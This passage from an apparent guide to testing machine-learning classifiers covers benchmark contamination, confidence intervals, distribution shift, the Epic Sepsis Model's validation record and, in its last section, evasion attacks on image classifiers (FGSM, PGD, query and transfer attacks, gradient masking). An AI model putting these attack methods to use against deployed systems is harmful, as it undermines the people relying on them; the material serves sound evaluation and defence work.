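OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, its reasoning showed that it knew from the software's release notes about a parameter the tests required. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so nobody can tell how much of the best score at the time, 80.9%, reflected programming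 ability. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, which seems right.

### How far a score could be from the truth

Even with clean data and correct labels, a test score is only an estimate. Suppose the evaluators have 100 launchers that the developer has never seen, and the invented classifier finds 90. Another 100 from the same population would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 such tests. For a share *p̂* of *n* independent cases, the Wilson interval is:

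(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 90 launchers out of 100, this gives a recall of between 82.6% and about 94%. The lower end is just below the commander's pass mark of 83%. So although the classifier scored seven points above the pass mark, the test doesn't quite rule out a recall below it.

False alarms are harder to estimate because a test produces only a few of the many that will occur in the field. Ten false alarms on 1,000 empty tiles give a rate of 1%, with an interval from 0.54% to 1.83%. On the day's 99,900 empty tiles, that interval gives about 540 to 1,830 false alarms. If the classifier also finds 90 launchers, precision could be anywhere from 5% to 14%.

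A test with no errors still leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* empty tiles, the upper 95% confidence bound on its false positive rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 tiles without a false alarm, the true rate could still be close to 1%, which would produce almost 1,000 false alarms a day. To show that the rate is below the analysts' limit of 0.19%, the classifier would have to raise no false alarms on about 1,600 empty tiles.

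The same reasoning gives the smallest test that could demonstrate a required recall. A classifier with a true recall of 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding 29 launchers in a row. Finding all 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 90%. If the evaluators want to allow one miss, they need 46 launchers.

Small tests like this are cheap, but many good models fail them. A classifier with a true recall of 95% would find all 29 launchers only 23% of the time, so a developer who is confident in the product should want a larger test.

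### Many images of few sites

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 100 launchers come from only 10 sites, with 10 at each, results from the same site are probably correlated, like those from neighbouring video frames.

Statisticians describe this with the within-site correlation, usually written *ρ*. It is 0 if results at the same site are no more alike than results at different sites, and 1 if the classifier finds either all the launchers at a site or none. With *k* launchers at each site, the number of independent launchers that would give the same information is:

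effective number = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.3, different test sets compare as follows:

| Launchers | Sites | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 77 |
| 100 | 10 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 33 |

The 100 launchers from 10 sites give only as much information as 27 independent ones, so the interval for a recall of 90% widens from 83–94% to about 73–97%. Photographing ten times as many launchers at the same sites would barely narrow it. To show a recall above 83%, the evaluators would need more than 40 sites with ten launchers each, if the classifier again found 90% of the launchers.

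A large dataset can therefore contain far fewer independent samples than its size suggests. *A2A-UAV* (2026) describes a collection of images and radar data for recognising drones in flight. The split correctly keeps each recording in one part, but the 27,059 test samples come from 26 recordings. If the correlation within a recording were also 0.3, those samples would give about as much information as 86 independent ones.

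In practice nobody knows *ρ* exactly, so a common alternative is the cluster bootstrap. Evaluators draw sites at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have as many as the test set contains. They calculate recall on all the launchers at those sites, repeat the process thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Jahan and colleagues drew whole objects instead of single photographs, and Kang drew whole driving sequences. Shulman did not draw whole groups, and reports an interval of 0.44 to 0.47 for the F1 of 0.46, which is far too narrow for a result that depends on eight recordings. No method works well with so few groups, so the only real remedy is to collect more.

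### Comparing two models

Evaluators should test competing models on the same cases and compare them case by case. Suppose a rival to the launcher classifier finds 83 of the same 100 launchers. Its 95% interval is 74% to 89%, which overlaps the first classifier's 83% to 94%, so the difference may look like chance. The individual results tell us more:

| | Rival finds it | Rival misses it |
|---|---|---|
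| **Classifier finds it** | 82 | 8 |
| **Classifier misses it** | 1 | 9 |

The 91 launchers that both classifiers found or both missed don't help show which is better. Of the other nine, the first classifier found eight and the second found one. If the two were equally good, each of those nine would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the first classifier is better. If they had instead disagreed on 17 launchers, with the first finding 12 and the second five, the totals would still be 90 and 83, but the probability of a split at least that lopsided would be 14%.

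This comparison is called McNemar's test, and it too assumes independent cases. If the eight launchers that only the first classifier found were all at one site, they would be closer to one independent case than to eight. Jahan and colleagues applied the test to individual photographs, several of which show the same object, so it probably overstates the evidence that their models differ, yet it still found no significant difference among six of them.

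### Choosing the best of many

When several models take the same test, the highest score usually overstates that model's true performance, because luck tends to help a model come first. If 20 versions of the launcher classifier all have a true recall of exactly 90% and make errors independently, the best of them will score about 95% on average on a test with 100 launchers. On a new set of launchers, that version would score about 90% on average. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but rarely removes it.

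The same thing happens when a developer submits one version after another and learns the score each time. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, reusing a test set doesn't always invalidate the result, but it may make the margin of error much wider, so the test set has to be larger. The simplest protection is to choose the version and its threshold on data the developer already has, run that version once on the independent test set, and report the result. If the version fails and the developer learns anything more than the fact that it failed, the next attempt needs new launchers.

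Using new launchers for each test doesn't solve the problem completely. A classifier with a true recall of 90% has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 launchers in one test, and a 38% chance of doing so at least once over ten such tests. A buyer who sees a perfect score should ask how many times the classifier was tested before that.

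## Testing under conditions the model was not trained for

A sealed test set that evaluators use only once protects against leakage and against choosing a model that scored well by luck, but it covers only the conditions in which its data was collected. If every launcher image was taken in summer, a recall of 90% applies only to summer, and a unit that deploys in January has no estimate of recall in winter. A difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift.

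### Three kinds of shift

The inputs, the prevalence and the relation between input and answer can each change, and each change needs a different response. The examples below all use the invented launcher classifier.

| What changes | Example | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs: new kinds of image appear, but the right answer for any given image stays the same | Snow covers ground that was bare in every training image | Collect and label images with snow |
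| The prevalence: launchers and empty tiles look as they did before, but the mix changes | Most launchers leave the area, so one tile in 10,000 contains one instead of one in 1,000 | Recalculate precision from recall and the false positive rate |
| The relation between input and answer: the same image now has a different right answer | The enemy starts firing rockets from ordinary container trucks, so an image that used to mean "no launcher" may now mean "launcher" | Label new images, then retrain and retest |

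A change in the relation between images and their correct labels is the hardest to notice, because the images can look the same as before. The model's score on the old test set will also stay the same, since the labels in that set record what container trucks used to be. Deployments often involve all three changes at once. For example, a winter campaign may bring snow, fewer launchers and a new kind of vehicle in the same month.

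### Shortcut learning

A model can also fail at a new site because it learned to rely on a cue that predicts the label only in the training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose most launchers in the training images stand at the end of a freshly bulldozed track. A classifier that learns to detect the tracks will make fewer training errors, but it will miss launchers parked on a motorway. Shaya's radar networks had learned shortcuts of this kind, since they could often name a vehicle that he had blacked out.

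*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a pattern a model learns in training may still work on ordinary test data but fail on data from a meaningfully different source. For example, a model that has learned to detect tracks instead of launchers will score well if the launchers in the test set also stand at the end of tracks.

A model may rely on the track even when the launcher itself is easy to recognise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed mathematically that simple linear classifiers can rely on such cues even in easy tasks. They found a geometric cause and a statistical one. Geometrically, a rule that uses the cue for most cases and the real features only for the exceptions can be simpler than one that uses the real features throughout. Statistically,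 when the cue nearly always accompanies the label, the model learns to rely on it early in training and is slow to stop. Training on more images of the same kind may therefore not remove the model's reliance on the cue.

Evaluators can look for a shortcut by collecting images in which the cue and the label disagree, such as launchers far from any track and tracks with no launcher here. They should report recall on the first group and the false positive rate on the second. Thinking of the right cue is the difficult part, and it usually takes someone who knows both the model and the subject of the images.

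### How an average hides a failure

Suppose an invented test contains 200 launchers, 180 in clear weather and 20 in snow. The classifier finds 171 of the 180 (95%) and 9 of the 20 (45%), so its overall recall is 180 / 200, or 90%. In a campaign where seven-tenths of the launchers are in snow, the same classifier would find:

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 45% = 60%

The classifier is the same, but the 90% was an average weighted by the weather in the test, and the campaign has different weather. With results for each condition, a commander can recalculate the average for any forecast. Recall falls below his pass mark of 83% once more than 24% of the launchers are in snow. The weights have to be shares of launchers, not shares of days or tiles, because launchers may avoid snow or hide in it.

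Splitting the results also shows how imprecise the estimate for snow is. Nine out of 20 gives a 95% interval from 26% to 66%. If recall in clear weather is 95%, recall in the campaign could be from about 47% to 75%. Even 75% is below the pass mark, so the test is large enough to reject the classifier for a snowy campaign, but too small to predict how badly it would do. False alarm results need to be split in the same way, since half-melted snow may produce far more false alarms than bare ground does.

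### Choosing the conditions

Testing starts with a list of factors that could plausibly affect the model's performance, because evaluators can't report on snow if nobody thought to collect snowy images. Image analysts, weather officers and people who know the enemy's vehicles should name the factors and the levels each can take. For the launcher classifier, they might choose terrain, weather, height of the sun, viewing angle and type of concealment, with four levels of each.

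Five factors with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing 100 launchers in each combination would require 102,400 launchers, more than any evaluator will get. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that performance in untested scenarios is unknown when a system has black-box AI components, so evaluators have to choose carefully which combinations to leave out.

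Combinatorial coverage is one way to choose. Instead of testing every combination of all the factors, evaluators make sure that every combination of any two appears somewhere. A small case with three factors at two levels has eight combinations, but four runs cover every pair:

| Run | Terrain | Weather | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Clear | None |
| 2 | Open | Snow | Netting |
| 3 | Forest | Clear | Netting |
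| 4 | Forest | Snow | None |

Sixteen runs are enough for five factors at four levels each, where a run is a set of images collected under one combination of conditions. Fewer runs could not cover every pair of levels, because any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. With 100 launchers per run, the whole test needs 1,600.

The plan is also a designed experiment, in which evaluators choose the conditions instead of accepting whatever the archive holds. If most snowy images in an archive also showed forest, evaluators could not tell whether snow or forest had lowered recall. The 16-run plan includes each type of weather in four runs, once with each terrain, once with each viewing angle and so on. Evaluators can therefore compare 400 launchers in snow with 400 in clear weather, with the same share of forest in both groups. However, the average over all 16 runs is not a forecast of recall in operation,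 because the plan gives rare and common conditions equal weight.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. In the small plan, no run has netted launchers in a snowy forest, so a classifier that failed only there would pass all four runs. The 16-run plan includes 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three levels, so it has a one in four chance of including any particular one.

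It can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. If snow alone is the problem, recall will fall in all four snowy runs. But if recall collapses in a single run, any of the ten pairs in that run could be the cause, since none of them appears in any other run. The evaluators then need extra runs that change one factor at a time. Comparing snow with clear weather also assumes that the factors act more or less separately, and 16 runs are too few to check this.

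No test plan covers factors that the experts left out, or conditions between the chosen levels. These gaps matter more for a learned model than for most engineered systems, because a small change in the input can sharply change its output. The Department of Defense lists this sensitivity among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI.

Once the runs show roughly where performance declines, evaluators can look for the point where it falls below the pass mark. Suppose the invented classifier's recall is 94% when the satellite looks straight down, 93% at 15 degrees from vertical, 88% at 30 degrees and 64% at 45 degrees. Recall falls below the pass mark of 83% between 30 and 45 degrees. A run at 37 degrees would roughly halve that range, while more images at 15 degrees would add little. The unit can then write the result into its rules, for instance by requiring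 that every image taken at more than 35 degrees go to an analyst.

### Whether familiar scores predict unfamiliar ones

Testing each condition costs money, and early evidence was mixed on whether a good score on familiar data guarantees a good score elsewhere. On ImageNetV2 (2019), the rebuilt ImageNet test described earlier, models scored lower but kept their ranking. Another benchmark, WILDS (2021), collected changes in data that arise in real use, such as tissue images from a new hospital or satellite images from later years.

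The hopeful finding is called "accuracy on the line". When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that someone who knows this line can use a new model's accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on shifted data. The usual check is R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

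*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests models on data pooled from several sources, such as hospitals, where the link between source and label changes after training. A model that has learned to recognise the source then makes mistakes. The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Across five training runs with different random seeds, a run's score on familiar data was not a good guide to its score on shifted data, and the researchers note that the WILDS team had found something similar. The size of the shift did predict the shifted score well.

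The experiment had only five runs, and because they differed only by chance, their scores on familiar data may have been too close together to reveal a line. It is therefore weak evidence against using the line to compare very different models, but stronger evidence against trusting a single model's worst-group score, which is often what a buyer has.

Some researchers try to estimate accuracy in the field without labels, for example from how confident the model is or how often several models agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods become unreliable when the data shift because they rely only on the model under test, whose predictions the shift has already biased. It proposes consulting a second, more general model. A unit could use such estimates to detect that something has changed, but they are a poor basis for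 approving a classifier.

On this evidence, scores on familiar data are useful mainly for deciding which supplier's model to test first, as with ImageNet scores. Fitting the line requires labelled images from the new conditions, and a buyer who has those can test the chosen model on them directly.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The difference can be large, as it was for a hospital model that predicts sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released the model, which repeatedly scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83.

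*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%), so about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

The gap came from different methods as well as different patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes as its ground truth and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a different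 question. Michigan's analysis is more relevant to a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors notice anything.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration. Epic said the low threshold would suit a rapid response team, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold could not have raised the 33% recall, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range.

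Epic's other, better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is about one for every 38 patients flagged, a rate some hospitals might accept.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000 adults, which suggests that the model had learned a shortcut. When predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect the doctors' own suspicions. This cue is still present when the model is in use, unlike the bulldozed track,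 but it arrives too late to help.

Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the model and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. One of the studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A higher rate of sepsis can't lower AUROC by itself, so patients with and without sepsis were probably harder to tell apart in those hospitals.

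Epic released a revised model in 2022. The company replaced the regression formula with an ensemble of decision trees, let hospitals tune the model on their own records, and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. An Epic spokesperson called that definition the best one for the new model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. In Epic's own tests, the model had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

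The largest independent evaluation mostly supports that claim. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the eligible sepsis cases in each system:

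| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall counting those cases as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The revised model outperformed the original in every system. The original's AUROC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its precision at 60% recall ranged from 7% to 14%. The revised model's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which suggests that Epic largely removed the shortcut.

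The last two rows of the table are less encouraging. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour with no blood count available. The model could not have warned anyone about these patients, who made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The thresholds also don't transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of even the eligible cases.

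A high average can hide poor performance on some patients within a single health system too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The overall AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, but 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was only 0.75. Much of the 0.89 probably reflects how easy it is to tell seriously ill patients from those with minor problems. The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

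Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the version without local tuning in three hospitals near Boston. AUROC was 0.86 when they scored each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant prediction, but 0.62 when they scored predictions hour by hour. Precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. The stay-level method overstates the model's performance partly because patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, so they have less time to set off a false alert.

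The change of unit may not explain the whole drop. Prediction-level AUROC was 0.84 over an eight-hour horizon at Mass General Brigham, and 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours in the four-system study. Local tuning and the method may each explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score could not benefit from the fact that sepsis usually appears early.

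A hospital considering the model should therefore test it on its own patients and report the results by ward. Mass General Brigham's approach is worth copying, because its software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. In the four-system study, staff saw the alerts, which may have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify suspected infection, so an alert could have been counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. The researchers acknowledge this risk, although they found no noticeable change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model was introduced.

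## Testing resistance to deliberately altered inputs

An enemy who studies a classifier can search for an alteration that makes it fail, including one that would almost never occur by chance. Snow can also hide a launcher, but where it falls doesn't depend on the classifier's weaknesses. Good results in snow, or on images with random noise added, are therefore poor evidence of how the classifier will perform against such an enemy.

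Suppose the invented launcher classifier simply multiplies the brightness of each of a tile's 250,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights are all the same size, but half are negative, and changing one pixel by the largest amount the test permits moves the score by 0.000002. If random noise brightens or darkens every pixel by that amount, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by 0.000002 × √250,000, or 0.001. An attacker who knows the weights can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that every change lowers the score, for a total drop of 0.5. A launcher tile that scored 0.83 would still score about 0.83 with the noise but 0.33 under attack, well below the threshold of 0.7. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in a similar enough way that an attack lowers their scores far more than random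 noise of the same size.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses probabilities to show why random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so it can hardly distinguish that system from one that never fails. Attacking a model can therefore be useful even when it has no adversary, because if a determined search can't make it fail, random inputs probably won't either.

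### Threat models

A robustness score is clear only if the evaluators state the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out standard terms for threat models in its report AI 100-2 (NIST (2025)).

An attacker may want to cause wrong answers, which NIST calls an integrity violation, make the system unusable, or extract private information from it. This section covers evasion attacks, which alter an input to a finished model to get a wrong answer. Poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data or the model itself, need different tests. An evasion attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. With the launcher classifier, a crew that wants to hide would try to prevent an alert on its own tile,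 which lowers recall. Somebody who wants to waste the analysts' time would try to cause alerts on empty tiles, which lowers precision. Evaluators should test these two attacks separately because a model may resist one and not the other.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its answers. NIST calls anything in between gray-box. It considers black-box attacks the most practical, but Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, because a model that resists an attacker with full knowledge will also resist one with less. They also follow the rule from cryptography of assuming that the enemy knows how the system works. A secret is acceptable only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out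 from the system's answers. An encryption key can meet both conditions, but a classifier's design probably can't.

The most common limit on how much an attacker may alter an image applies to each pixel separately. If the limit, written *ε*, is 8/255, the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than 8 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers call this an L∞ limit. An L2 limit instead restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Either way, the limit must be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Launcher crews have nets and paint and can't edit single pixels, so a pixel limit makes the test precise but doesn't describe well what the crews can do.

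An attacker needs computing time and, in a black-box attack, permission to query the model. Limiting queries in a test makes sense if the model runs on a server that counts them. Limiting computing time rarely makes sense because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000.

A complete threat model for the invented classifier might be: "The attacker wants to prevent an alert on a tile that contains a launcher. They have a copy of the model and unlimited computing time, and can change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255."

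### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x*, *y* is the right answer and *D* measures the size of a change, then:

robust accuracy = share of cases where *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ with *D*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*

Suppose a tile has a million permitted variations and the model is right about all but one. The model's average accuracy on the variations is 99.9999%, but the tile counts as a failure in robust accuracy. The unaltered tile is one of the permitted variations, so any tile the model gets wrong without an attack also counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

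Attack success rates need a stated denominator. If a model gets 90 of 100 cases right without an attack and 60 right under attack, the attack has made 30 more answers wrong. That is 30% of all cases, or 33% of those the model got right without the attack. Research papers use both versions.

Nobody can calculate robust accuracy by trying every permitted change. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, measure only 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. If each of these 3,072 values can take 17 levels (from 8 below the original to 8 above), the number of possible variations of one image has 3,780 digits. Evaluators instead use an attack, a method of searching for a change that makes the model misclassify the image.

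If a search finds an altered image that the model misclassifies, anyone can check the image to confirm the failure. A search that finds none doesn't prove the model is robust in that case, because a better search might succeed. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, which further attacks can lower but not raise. Some methods can prove a lower bound for certain models, but the scores that suppliers quote usually come from attacks.

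Counting a case as missed if any tested attack hides it gives a tighter upper bound on recall under attack than using the strongest attack alone. Suppose a classifier finds 90 of 100 launchers without an attack. One attack hides 30 of the 90 and another hides 40, and both attacks hide 25 of the same launchers. Recall is 60% under the first attack and 50% under the second. But an attacker who can choose either method for each launcher can hide 30 + 40 − 25 = 45 launchers, so recall under attack is at most 45%.

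### Gradient attacks

Most white-box attacks use the model's gradient. Developers train a network by reducing its loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would increase or reduce the loss, and how quickly. An attacker uses this to change the pixels in ways that increase the loss.

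The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by the full permitted amount:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

Here *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its gradient, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel. This is the attack used on the simple classifier above. For a real network, the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so a full step may go past the point where the model fails. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method in 2014 to show how nearly linear networks are. Carlini and colleagues note that it was never meant to be a strong attack and warn evaluators not to rely on it alone.

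Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = proj(*x*ₜ + *α* × sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)))

Here *x*ₜ is the altered image after *t* steps and *α* is the step size. The projection, proj, returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, may change by at most 8 levels, and the step size is 2. The search begins at a random permitted value, say 103. If the gradient is positive each time, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

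PGD can still miss a change that would cause an error. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) explain one way this happens in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. When there are several classes, the gradient may lead towards a wrong class that the allowed change cannot reach, even though it could reach another in a different direction. Evaluators therefore repeat the search from several random starting points, or aim at each wrong class in turn. Carlini and colleagues cite work that found at least 10 starting points effective.

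### Attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can't see inside the model can still send it images and learn from the answers. NIST divides these attacks into two kinds. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence score. The attacker brightens a small group of pixels, checks whether the launcher score rises or falls, and estimates the gradient from many such trials. Decision-based attacks use only the final answer, such as "alert" or "no alert". The best known, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it gradually closer to the original, rejecting any step that makes the answer right again.

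Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was not unusual for these attacks to need more than 100,000 queries, but NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. A query limit that once gave adequate protection may therefore no longer do so.

A transfer attack may need no queries to the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples for it with a white-box attack, and uses them on the target. This often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes. According to NIST, researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection this way, by training a copy of the model and using what they learned from it to attack the real system.

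### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD has settings, such as the step size, and a poor choice makes a model look stronger than it is. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a package that needs no such tuning. It combines four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. The same method with a different loss, based on the gap between the model's output for the right class and its highest output for a wrong one. Multiplying all the outputs by 1,000 would not change any answer, but it can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to almost nothing. The second loss is unaffected.
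3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. The Square Attack, a score-based attack that tries random changes to square patches of the image and uses no gradients.

A case counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare models. It reports accuracy without an attack, accuracy under AutoAttack and, if somebody has found a stronger attack on a model, the lowest accuracy known. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel:

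| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An ordinary model classifies nearly 95% of these images correctly without an attack and none of them under attack. The leading model, from a paper published in 2024, still misclassifies more than a quarter of them under attack. The best accuracy under attack was 65.87% in late 2020, so it has risen by about 8 points in more than five years. On RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model's accuracy is 75.22% without an attack and 42.66% under attack.

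The leading models all use some form of adversarial training, in which developers make adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers to them. NIST notes that this takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose ordinary training gives the invented classifier a recall of 90% without an attack and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gives 80% and 50%. If attackers alter a share *q* of the launcher tiles, the unit would find equally many launchers with either version when 90(1 − *q*) = 80(1 − *q*) + 50*q*, or *q* = 1/6. If attackers alter a smaller share, the unit would find more launchers with the ordinary version.

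For conventional designs, AutoAttack seems to come close to the best attacks anyone has tried. Among the top 20 models in the table, its score is more than half a point above the lowest known accuracy for only three. Two of these use MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to an existing model, and the third uses a neural ODE, an unusual kind of network component. AutoAttack's score would have put one MeanSparse model first, but a stronger attack lowered it to second place.

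Some models may appear robust only because the attacks used to test them were weak. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested nearly 50 defended models with an attack that learns good starting directions for its search and stops spending time on the images that are hardest to attack. It produced a lower robust accuracy than earlier methods for every model, with about a tenth of the steps on average.

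### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can defeat a gradient attack without making the model any more robust, an effect researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a supplier adds a step that rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the launcher classifier processes the tile. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the score under PGD will look excellent. But a change of 8 levels can still move many pixels to the next multiple, and the right combination of these changes may still hide the launcher.

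An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by running the system as normal but calculating the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If a defence makes random changes to each image instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. These are adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular model and its defence.

Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defences against adversarial examples. In 2017, Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such examples. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several defences that masked gradients by skipping the step that obstructed the gradient calculation. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more defences, according to NIST, and urged developers to design adaptive attacks on their own defences instead of running only well-known ones. NIST warned in 2025 that defences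 in this field have a history of being tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks.

Carlini and colleagues say that a test without adaptive attacks has "very limited utility". They advise evaluators to ask why a defence might stop existing attacks, and then to change the attack accordingly. This takes skill and access to the defence. According to their paper, the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. A buyer can avoid most of this rebuilding by requiring the supplier to deliver working code, the trained model and a description of every processing step.

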